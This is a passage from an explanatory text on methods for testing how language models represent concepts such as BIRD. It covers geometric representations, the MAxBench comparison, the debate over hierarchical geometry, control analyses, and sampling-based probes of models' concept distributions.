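In the toy layer described earlier, "robin" was at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), "penguin" at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and "bat" at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The birds average (0.75, 0.45, 0.2), and subtracting the bat's activation gives d = (0.65, −0.45, 0). The dot product with d is 0.23 for the robin, 0.35 for the penguin and −0.34 for the bat. Both birds score well above the bat, but the penguin scores higher than the robin, whereas the probe's rule put the robin first. This happens because the only non-bird in the sample flies, so d gives a negative weight to the second number, which seemed to represent flight. A tester who wants to compare scores with typicality ratings therefore needs a wide range of non-birds, including fish, furniture and aeroplanes.

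Training a linear probe also gives a direction, but it does so by adjusting the probe's weights step by step to reduce classification errors. This direction often separates the training examples better than a difference of averages does. But Gangloff cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which directions from averages influenced a model's behaviour more than directions from probes of similar accuracy.

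Adding a threshold turns a direction into a region, which is everything on one side of a plane. For several categories, such as BIRD, MAMMAL and FISH, the tester can train a classifier with one set of weights per category. The region for BIRD is then wherever BIRD's score is highest, and a plane separates it from each of the other regions. (The lattice hypothesis also builds concepts from half-spaces, one for each attribute.) Regions defined in these ways usually extend to infinity, so most of each region is far from any activation that real text would produce.

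A polytope is a solid with flat faces, such as a pyramid. To build one for the kinds of animal, the tester estimates a vector for each of MAMMAL, BIRD, REPTILE and FISH, and takes all the weighted averages of the four. This gives a tetrahedron with one kind at each corner. BIRD could itself be a polytope, with OWL, DUCK and other kinds of bird at its corners. Since a tetrahedron has only three dimensions and activations have many more, an activation will almost never be exactly inside it, so the tester has to decide how close an activation must be to count as inside.

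An affine subspace is a flat slice of latent space that need not pass through the origin. Its points have the form

Lq + b

where b is the slice's centre, the columns of L are the directions in which it extends, and q says how far to go along each. The tester can set b to the average bird activation and find L by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions in which a set of points varies most. With only a robin and a penguin, the slice is the line through both, with centre (0.75, 0.45, 0.2) and direction (0.3, 0.7, −0.2).

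A curved manifold suits concepts whose values have an order. For the days of the week, the tester averages the activations for each day, reduces the seven averages to a few dimensions with PCA, and draws a smooth curve through them from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday.

| Shape | What the tester assumes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud of points | New examples will be near old ones | The shape is unknown, or the tester favours exemplar theory |
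| Direction | One number captures the concept | The question is whether something is more or less of a bird |
| Region | Flat boundaries separate the concept from its rivals | The test is about membership, or about "and", "or" and "not" |
| Polytope | The list of kinds is complete | The concept divides into a few known kinds |
| Affine subspace | Members vary in several ways, without curvature | The tester wants to generate varied examples |
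| Curved manifold | The values have a known order | The concept is a quantity or a cycle |

### A curve that looks like a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a clear example of a curved representation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have a fixed line width, so to predict the text, a model has to detect when a line is full. It receives only tokens, so it must somehow track the number of characters since the last line break.

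The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activations after an early layer, which gave 150 points. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these points. In those six dimensions the points formed a twisting curve, which looks much like a helix in the first three. The character count alone fixes a position on the curve, but the curve bends through all six dimensions.

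A linear probe alone would not have revealed this curve. The probe predicted the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a tester who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model represented the count as a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary, while putting all the counts on a straight line wouldn't keep them distinct enough.

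They also checked that the model used the curve. Erasing the subspace that contained it did much more damage than erasing a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, the model changed its predictions about where to break the line. (Researchers can also steer a model by moving its activations along such a curve.)

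BIRD probably has no such curve, because robins, owls and penguins have no natural order. Some attributes of birds, such as body size, could well have such a curve.

### Comparing the shapes: MAxBench

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for finding a concept's representation, on six concepts and four models. It proposes that a good representation should be complete and exclusive, meaning that a tester can recover from it everything relevant to the concept and nothing else. A representation of ANIMALS that produced only mammals would be incomplete, and one that also produced vehicles wouldn't be exclusive.

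The concepts were ANIMALS, COUNTRIES, VEHICLES, PLANTS, DAYS and YEARS. For each member, such as "owl", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that ended in that word. The researchers removed the word and recorded the activation just before it, at one chosen layer per model. For concepts with subcategories, they repeated the analysis on ten incomplete versions of the data. Five left out a whole subcategory, such as birds, and five left out individual members.

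To compare shapes as different as a line and a curve, they drew random points from each one. They then gave the model an unrelated instruction and replaced its activation h with a mixture of h and the sampled point s:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They chose the strength α on separate prompts. They then took 30 points from each representation for each of five test prompts. Another language model gave each resulting text three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, fluency, and following the instruction. A fourth score measured how evenly the texts covered different members and categories. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four, which is low if any one is low.

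| How the tester represents the concept | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Direction from two averages | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Several directions from a sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Affine subspace from differences between averages | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
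| Fitted Gaussian cloud | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Round cloud about the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large stock.)

The affine subspace beat the single direction in all four models. The round cloud helps explain why. It uses the concept's average but has no preferred directions, and it did nearly as well as the affine subspace in the smallest model. So in that model, the concept's location in latent space mattered more than how its members vary. In the other three, both were necessary. Scores varied widely across concepts and versions of the data, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 for the affine subspace on Llama, so the small differences in the table mean little.

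Prompting the model for the concept worked better, on average, than every other method in the three larger models. This suggests that none of these shapes captures all the information the model has about animals. Researchers still have reason to look inside the network, because a prompt shows only that the model can produce text about animals.

The comparison mostly leaves out curved manifolds. The curve-fitting methods, in their current form, need values with an order, such as days or years, and the main test of them covered only DAYS. In that test, the curve scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the best of any method, and 1.71 on Llama, slightly below all five affine methods. When the researchers left some days out of the fit, the curve's scores on the three larger models fell to between 1.64 and 1.84. These results don't show whether ANIMALS or BIRD has a curved representation.

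The benchmark also only partly tests exclusivity. A text gets full marks for expressing the concept if it clearly mentions an animal, whatever else the sampled point added. For example, a representation that mixed ANIMALS with a tendency towards encyclopaedic prose could still score well.

### Whether training should produce directions

Testers mostly look for directions because they are simple and often work. Two theoretical papers offer a deeper reason. *I Predict Therefore I Am* models text as the product of hidden concepts with discrete values. It proves that, under certain conditions, predicting the next token leads a network to represent the log probabilities of those concepts, up to an invertible linear transformation. This is called an identifiability theorem because it shows how far the data determine the hidden causes.

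Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove a closely related theorem. In their model, concepts z₁ to zₖ generate both the text x and the next token. The final activation f(x) then satisfies

f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(zₖ | x)] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Suppose one of the concepts is BIRD, with the values "yes" and "no". In one text the probability of "yes" is 0.99 and in another it is 0.01, and the texts are alike in every other concept. By the formula, their activations differ by log(99), or about 4.6, times the difference between the "yes" and "no" columns of A. Since those columns are the same for all texts, BIRD has a fixed direction.

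The proof needs three conditions. First, the vocabulary must be diverse enough that the differences between output vectors span the whole latent space, which is easy to satisfy. Second, the text must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. That is plausible after a long article about owls, but less so after "I saw a". Third, learning which token came next must barely change the probabilities of the concepts, whichever token it is. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a single token usually bears on only a few concepts. But if BIRD is one of the concepts, "robin" makes it almost certain and "hammer" makes it unlikely, so the condition seems to fail for the sort of words that a test of BIRD would use.

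Even where the theorem holds, many different sets of concepts could produce the same activations, so it doesn't determine which direction corresponds to BIRD. Liu and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one text. The theorem also covers only the final activation, while most testers work with middle layers. The theorem is a reason to try directions first, but testers still have to check each one.

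### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, or cosine for short, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions have a cosine near 0, so a cosine near 0 does not by itself show that a network keeps two concepts apart.

The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. In n dimensions each number is typically about 1/√n in size, so each product is about 1/n, and for random vectors it is as likely to be negative as positive. The n products therefore largely cancel out. Their sum averages 0, with a standard deviation of

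√n × 1/n = 1/√n

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions, so it is often large. The standard deviation falls to 0.10 in 100 dimensions and 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, where about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

A small cosine should therefore be compared with the cosine typical of unrelated directions in the same model. Gangloff compared the vector for each emotion with the direction that most strongly makes a model write the emotion's name, and found an average cosine of 0.09 in the larger model. This is more than six times the chance level, since unrelated directions in that model typically give about 0.014. A cosine of 0.01 between BIRD and PREDATOR would be close to chance, so it would not be evidence that the network has learned to separate them.

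### The dispute over the geometry of hierarchies

The best-known dispute over such cosines concerns *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). In it, Park, Choe and colleagues asked how a network represents the fact that a bird is an animal. They first whitened the network's output vectors, which means they shifted and rescaled them to average zero and vary equally in every direction.

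Their argument starts from what a vector for ANIMAL ought to do. Adding it to an activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make "robin" more likely relative to "dog". This is possible only if the vector has the same dot product with every animal word. It follows that the vector for ANIMAL is perpendicular to whatever has to be added to it to get BIRD:

ANIMAL · (BIRD − ANIMAL) = 0

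A similar argument implies that ANIMAL is perpendicular to the difference between BIRD and MAMMAL. A set of kinds, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, forms a polytope with one kind at each corner.

To test these predictions, Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they used 70% of the words to estimate a direction along which the category's words had a high average and little spread, then tested it on the other 30%. In Gemma-2B, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The cosine between each parent category and the difference between child and parent was also close to 0, as they had predicted.

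Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that these results are ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"](S10).

They ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that shouldn't show this geometry. Using words for emotions, they found that the vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They then made up five nonsense categories, each with roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same right angles and polytopes. Even random output vectors that came from no trained model gave similar pictures.

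Golechha and colleagues explain this with an invented hierarchy. Suppose whitening makes the vectors for six words exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Call the first three words "bleggs", whatever they mean, and call the first word alone a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

BLEGG = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

LANT − BLEGG = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of these is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the nonsense hierarchy has the right angle that Park and colleagues describe. (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, which makes the product −2. Averages match how Park and colleagues set a vector's length.) Real vocabularies have far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions most pairs will be nearly perpendicular.

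The polytopes are even easier to explain, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and in thousands of dimensions they almost never do. Another random vector will almost never fall inside the tetrahedron.

The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that address part of this challenge. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0, as expected. If child and parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is −0.71, because the difference contains the parent with a minus sign. So high dimensions alone don't produce the right angle. The parent's words also have to include the child's, as the bleggs include the lant.

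In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, which destroyed the meanings but kept the nesting of the categories. The right angle remained, as Golechha and colleagues would predict. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained every word in the child's. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles do reflect meaning.

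This control may be weaker than it looks, because the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms. If "robin" is missing from the parent's sample, "Robin" or "robins" may still be in it. In a trained model these forms probably have similar vectors, which would largely restore the nesting, whereas shuffling scatters them. Sampling all forms of a word together would settle this. Better evidence comes from sibling categories such as BIRD and MAMMAL, neither of which contains the other. Their vectors were clearly similar in the real model and nearly perpendicular after shuffling. Even with these controls, the polytopes remain poor evidence of anything the model has learned.

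Even a real geometric pattern that carries information about meaning can be only a by-product of which words occur together, without any special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial word vectors by assuming only that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. These vectors had roughly the same right angles as Gemma's between a parent word's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The right angles disappeared when the wrong parents were substituted.

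The right angles also don't appear everywhere. Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the mathematical concepts and did not find right angles. Those concepts often have names of several tokens, and their vectors came from whole texts instead of single words. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports right angles across layers for WordNet concepts, with an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child. It also reports a cosine of about −0.30 between siblings after subtracting the parent. The sibling figure needs a control too, because if a parent is the average of four equally spread children, the cosine between siblings after subtraction is −0.33 whatever the vectors mean.

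### Controls for every test

The same kinds of error can affect a test of sampling, invariance or combination, so each needs controls that the tester plans beforehand.

**Held-out words.** A linear probe in 2,048 dimensions can split 400 words into any two groups without error, because it has more weights than words to fit. Its accuracy on its training words is therefore not evidence that the network has the concept. The tester should train the probe on some bird words and test it on others, with "robin", "Robin" and "robins" all in the training set or all in the test set. Leaving a whole kind out of training, such as all waterbirds, makes the test harder, as in MAxBench.

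**Shuffled labels.** The tester randomly reassigns the labels "bird" and "not bird", keeping the same number of each, and repeats the whole analysis. If the probe still does well on held-out words, the procedure has a flaw, such as an overlap between training and test words. For a hierarchy, it is better to shuffle the vectors and keep the categories nested, because the nesting itself can produce right angles. Nava and Wyart also used a stricter shuffle that moved vectors only within each small tree of concepts. This checks whether the result depends on where the concepts sit in the tree or only on which concepts it contains.

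**Random word sets.** The tester invents categories, such as one containing "teapot", "gravel" and "Tuesday", and analyses each exactly like BIRD. Of all the controls, this one most weakened the evidence for the polytopes. It is particularly useful for claims about shape because, unlike yes-or-no tests, they have no obvious chance level.

**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights still gives different words different activations and mixes in some context. If its representation of BIRD looks as good as the trained model's, the representation comes from the network's design or from the analysis rather than from training. The untrained network should have the same architecture and vocabulary as the trained one, and the tester should process its activations the same way.

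**Matched word frequency.** Many bird names are rare, and rare words often consist of several tokens. A probe trained on "nightingale" and "table" may therefore learn to detect rare words rather than birds. For each bird, the tester should choose a non-bird that is about as common and has the same number of tokens. In longer texts, a probe can also rely on the surrounding vocabulary. In Gangloff's study, a simple representation of each text based on word counts separated the mathematical concepts with a score of 0.98, while the models' activations scored 0.72–0.79 (chance is 0.5). A probe for BIRD tested on whole passages should likewise have to outperform a baseline that counts words such as "nest" and "feathers".

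A tester who tries every layer of a model and reports only the best one will overstate the result. If a model had 30 independent layers, each with a 5% chance of giving a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Nava and Wyart avoided this bias in their check on activations by using the exact middle layer of each model. A tester can also choose the layer using one set of birds and report the result on another, or report the results for all the layers.

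The controls are most useful when the tester runs them many times. One random word set might score badly by luck, but a thousand give a range of scores to compare with BIRD's. If 200 of them score as high as BIRD, the result isn't evidence of anything special about birds, even if BIRD's score is 0.95.

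## Testing whether the model can produce examples of a concept

People who see one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually write more examples of it. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's model of handwriting can do this too. It represents each character as a program that combines pen strokes according to relations, such as one stroke starting where another ends. The program includes some randomness, so each run draws the character a little differently. The model also recognises characters by estimating how likely each program is to have drawn them.

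Nobody has a program like this for BIRD, so a tester has to infer p(x | BIRD) from a system's answers. One way is to ask the system for birds. Another is a method Sanborn and Griffiths devised for people, which uses a participant's choices as the steps of a sampling algorithm. Researchers have since applied this method to language models.

### People as steps in an algorithm

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the two-way choice in Sanborn and Griffiths's method with a slider, because each choice gives at most one bit of information, which makes the method slow. Suppose the task is to find the colour of a strawberry, and three numbers describe each colour: hue, saturation and lightness. One participant uses the slider to adjust the hue to match the word "strawberry" while the other two numbers stay fixed. The next participant starts from the result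 and adjusts the saturation, and so on. This is a human version of Gibbs sampling, a standard algorithm that samples a new value for one dimension of an object at a time.

Harrison and colleagues tried both methods on eight words, including "lemon" and "sunset". New participants rated the slider colours as better matches for the words, and the ratings rose further when the researchers averaged ten people's answers at each step. But averaging also changes what the method measures. On their account of how people choose, the colours come from a distribution proportional to

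p(x | c)^γ

where γ is larger when people's choices are less noisy. At γ = 1 this is the concept's own distribution. Averaging raises γ, which exaggerates the best examples. If two reds have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then γ = 2 gives them weights of 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31% after rescaling. The averaged data are therefore a better guide to the ideal strawberry red than to how much strawberries vary. (A language model's temperature setting changes its token probabilities in the same way, with 1/temperature in place of γ.)

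### The colour of a strawberry according to GPT-4

*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) compared four procedures on GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models at the time. GPT-4 received each colour only as three numbers.

| Procedure | Question for GPT-4 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Which colour matches a strawberry? | The colour it names |
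| Direct sampling | Does this random colour match a strawberry? | Each colour it accepts |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Which of these two colours matches a strawberry better? | The colour it chooses, which then becomes the current colour |
| Gibbs sampling | Which value should replace the missing number? | The completed colour |

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. In nine steps out of ten, the researchers made a small random change to the current colour and offered GPT-4 the old and new versions. In the tenth they offered a colour from anywhere in the space, so that the chain could leave a bad area. The method assumes that GPT-4 chooses by the formula given earlier for people, known as the Barker rule, so a colour's chance is its share of the pair's total. Here are three steps with invented weights, proportional to p(x | STRAWBERRY):

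| Step | Current colour | Candidate | Chance of choosing the candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet (274, 81, 47), weight 1 | brick red (12, 70, 40), weight 9 | 9/10 | candidate |
| 2 | brick red (12, 70, 40), weight 9 | brighter red (8, 74, 44), weight 15 | 15/24 | candidate |
| 3 | brighter red (8, 74, 44), weight 15 | coral (5, 68, 52), weight 5 | 5/20 | current colour |

The brighter red counts as a sample twice, because staying at a colour is also a step. Over many steps it should turn up three times as often as coral, since its weight is three times as large. The rule keeps this ratio stable. When the chain is at the brighter red and coral is the candidate, it moves a quarter of the time. When it is at coral and the brighter red is the candidate, it moves three quarters of the time. If the chain is at the brighter red three times as often, the moves in the two directions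 balance, because 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. This works without anyone knowing the weights, as long as GPT-4 chooses in these proportions. If it always chose the better colour, the chain would move to the best red nearby and mostly stay there.

Gibbs sampling usually gets to a plausible colour much sooner. Starting from a muted violet at (270, 50, 50), GPT-4 might change the hue to 355, then the saturation to 85, then the lightness to 45, reaching a strawberry red in three answers. In the experiment, the Gibbs chains typically settled within ten iterations, while the chains of two-way choices were the slowest.

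Zhu and colleagues used six objects: chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. They ran each procedure for 500 iterations at temperature 1, and ran every procedure except direct prompting four times from different starting points. They compared the results with the averaged human colours from Harrison and colleagues.

### What a distance of 0.9 means

To compare the colours, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 boxes and estimated how much of each distribution was in each box. They then computed the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no box in common:

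H² = ½ Σ (√p(box | human) − √p(box | GPT-4))²

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Markov chain | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

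Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two procedures that adapt to earlier answers, the Markov chain and Gibbs sampling, did much better than the two that don't. The averages support this only for the Markov chain, and its advantage is small. The researchers also measured the distance between GPT-4's most likely colour and people's. On that measure, direct sampling (5.0 on average) did nearly as well as the Markov chain (4.8) and better than Gibbs sampling (6.6).

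Small samples spread over many boxes give large distances even when the underlying distributions are identical, so distances this close to 1 don't necessarily mean that GPT-4's idea of a strawberry has almost nothing in common with ours. The human data contain 150 colours per word (five chains of 30 steps), against 500 in each GPT-4 run. If both sets were independent draws from one distribution spread evenly over all 1,800 boxes, the expected distance would be about 0.93, assuming no smoothing of the counts. If the distribution filled only 200 boxes evenly, it would still be about 0.59. Strawberry colours probably fill fewer than 200 boxes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole distance. Zhu and colleagues don't give the distance between two groups of people, which is needed to work out how much chance explains. They could have estimated it roughly by splitting the human chains into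 two halves.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 in two other ways. Averaging had sharpened the human data, so even a model that sampled perfectly from p(x | STRAWBERRY) would not have matched them. The human participants could also see the colours, while GPT-4 had only numbers. Most people who know what a strawberry looks like would do badly if they had to choose between [0, 53, 12] and [274, 81, 47]. The results are therefore very weak evidence against GPT-4 having the concept. The experiment now matters mainly for its method.

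### When the chain misleads

The method assumes that a model's answers are random draws in the right proportions. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed what can go wrong if they aren't. In one of their tasks, the model is told how many of ten coin flips came up heads and predicts the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulate ten new flips of a coin with the predicted bias, show the model the result, and repeat. The predictions should eventually reveal what biases the model expects coins to have.

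A model might instead simply copy the proportion, so that 3 heads in 10 becomes 30 in 100. The number of heads in the simulated flips then varies by chance until a round gives ten or none, after which it stays fixed. Chance doesn't change the average proportion across chains, so of those that start from 3 heads, 30% end at all heads and 70% at none. The model would then appear to have a prior that every coin is completely biased, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior". GPT-4o mini behaved much like this even at temperature 1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached similar distributions from every starting point.

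Cui and Yu recommend varying the starting point and comparing the results. Zhu and colleagues did this kind of check with their four runs, but it can't detect every problem. If a model gives a hue of 355 whatever the other numbers are, all the chains will agree perfectly but contain no information about how much the hue of strawberries varies.

More recent models still have trouble drawing at random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from simple distributions, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability. All the models failed, often because they favoured particular numbers such as 7 and 42. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B chose 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. The later stages of training may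 be partly responsible. When Gu and colleagues read the digit probabilities from two small models, the versions with only the first phase of training gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the finished versions gave one digit a probability of about two thirds.

So if a model answers "robin" in 60 out of 100 separate conversations, "robin" may just be a favourite answer, like 42. The model might still accurately represent how common and how typical robins are. A tester should neither conclude from this repetition that the model lacks BIRD nor treat the frequency of its answers as a direct measure of p(x | BIRD).

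Asking for all hundred birds in one conversation creates the opposite problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see its earlier numbers, it tended to move away from recent ones. A model that avoids birds it has just named will seem more varied than it does in separate conversations, so it is worth testing both ways. A convenient measure of variety is 2 to the power of the entropy:

variety = 2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ)

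where pᵢ is the share of valid answers that name bird i. A system that always answers "robin" scores 1. One whose valid answers are robins, penguins and owls in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 scores about 2.9, slightly less than the 3 it would get for naming them equally often.

### Sampling an imaginary bird

The handwriting programs produced new characters, whereas a model that lists robins and owls may only be repeating a list from its training text. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, developed a procedure that would suit a harder test. Their example describes a cat by its hours of sleep, breed, age and coat. The model first fills in all four attributes. The algorithm then picks one at random, shows the model the other three in random order, and has it fill in the missing one again. The algorithm repeats this step many times.

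For BIRD, the attributes might be weight, diet, habitat and ability to fly. Each state of the chain would describe a possible bird, real or not, and the tester would check whether its attributes fit together. A flightless bird that weighs 30 grams and crosses the Sahara every autumn would be a bad example.

A model's answers may not fit any single distribution. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of flying birds swim and 80% of flightless birds do. In other prompts, it estimates that 50% of swimming birds fly and 80% of non-swimming birds do. By the first pair of answers, the odds of swimming are 16 times lower for birds that fly. By the second pair, the odds of flying are only 4 times lower for birds that swim. These two ratios must be equal in any real population, so no population of birds fits all four answers. Choi and colleagues show that if the model gives every possible value some chance,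 the chain still converges, but to a compromise between the conflicting answers. The distribution that a tester finds then partly depends on the procedure, and the model may not have a single p(x | BIRD).

The compromise can still be better than a single pass. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether proposed answers to maths problems were correct. Its accuracy was 79% when it judged 64 answers in one pass in random order, and 89% after it repeatedly revised individual judgements in light of the others. Choi and colleagues tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the method needs many more queries than a single pass.

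A tester who can see a model's token probabilities may not need a chain. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, infer an underlying distribution from these probabilities. They stress that the distribution summarises the model's behaviour and isn't an object stored inside the model.

### Kinds of dog, fir and orchid

Using verbal categories avoids the problem of describing colours by number. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of things in 187 everyday categories, such as kinds of dog or pasta. They then gave nearly the same task to eight openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

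Pedrotti and colleagues counted an answer as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian text. On average, 67% of the models' answers passed, ranging from 53% for Mistral-7B to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. Food was the easiest area, at 85%, and plants were the hardest, at 52%. People also listed the fewest common answers for plants. The Llama model's failed answers often extended a pattern from real names. It went from "red fir" and "Douglas fir" to "white Scotch fir", and from a five-armed candelabrum to one with thirteen arms.

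This measure of validity rejects some real examples and accepts some wrong ones. Pedrotti and colleagues list a red fir from California and an oak-leaved geranium among the invented plants, but both exist (*Abies magnifica* and *Pelargonium quercifolium*). Some of the models' names for them probably didn't match the usual Italian wording. Some models also gave "calf" as a kind of leg, which passes because the word is common, although a calf is part of a leg. A test of the concept BIRD should check answers against a list of species that includes synonyms, as well as a body of text.

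Pedrotti and colleagues also compared the answers that came most readily to people and to models. They scored each answer by how many people gave it and how early it appeared in their lists. Even for the model closest to people, Mistral's Nemo-12B, only 24% of the top five answers matched. For dogs, both top fives included the Labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever. People's other two answers were the dachshund and chihuahua, and the model's were the beagle and husky.

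A low match of this kind is weak evidence about whether a model has the concept, since a beagle is as much a dog as a dachshund is. The sampling criterion requires valid and varied examples, not the ones that Italians think of first. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, against 5 from the human participants, so it would fail a test of similarity to people because it gave more valid examples. The 24% would be easier to interpret if we also had the match between two groups of Italians.

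The models were much better at recognizing a category from examples than at producing examples. When given up to ten of the people's answers and asked to identify the category from all 187, they were right 84–98% of the time. Part of this task was too easy, because the answers often contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does in Italian. Accuracy dropped to 38–64% when the models had to choose from only 12 broader categories, such as plants or vehicles. This suggests they were relying partly on which words occur together, since picking from 12 options should otherwise have been easier than picking from 187.

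### Typicality and compression

People who list birds tend to start with typical ones, so p(x | BIRD) should be higher for robins than for penguins. Another of Pedrotti and colleagues' tests checked whether a model gave "X is a kind of Y" a higher probability when X was the answer that came most readily to people than when it was the one that came least readily. Llama 3.1 70B passed for 61–73% of categories, depending on how many answers people had given, compared with 50% for guessing. Several smaller models scored close to 50%.

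In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for typicality inside more than 40 models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They first grouped the items by how close their vectors were in each model and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

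The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird" or "penguin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. The layers that separated the categories best generally matched the human ratings less closely than the input layer did.

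These correlations don't show that chatbots are insensitive to typicality. The cosine between two word vectors doesn't measure how likely a model is to name a robin when asked for a bird, and a model may store typicality in some other form. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's ratings of how typical things were correlated with people's at 0.60–0.64. For the sampling criterion, the more relevant test is whether the birds a model names most often, over many prompts, are the ones people find typical.

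Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two costs:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight animals in two categories of four, complexity is 1 bit, since knowing the category halves the possibilities. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. The score combines complexity and distortion, and β (1 in this study) sets the balance between them. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

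Shani and colleagues interpret this as models favouring compact statistics and people favouring richer meanings. But the clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that groups points to keep this kind of distortion small. If the distances for the human categories also come from the models' vectors, the human categories could hardly have done better. In that case, the result mostly reflects k-means and gives little reason to think that a model's concept of BIRD is poorer than a person's. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between the cost and how well models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

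### Producing and recognising

In the handwriting model, one program both produced characters and recognised them. If a language model has a single concept of BIRD, it should likewise accept its own examples of birds and reject its own examples of non-birds. Mancoridis and colleagues ran this kind of check in the study of definitions described earlier.

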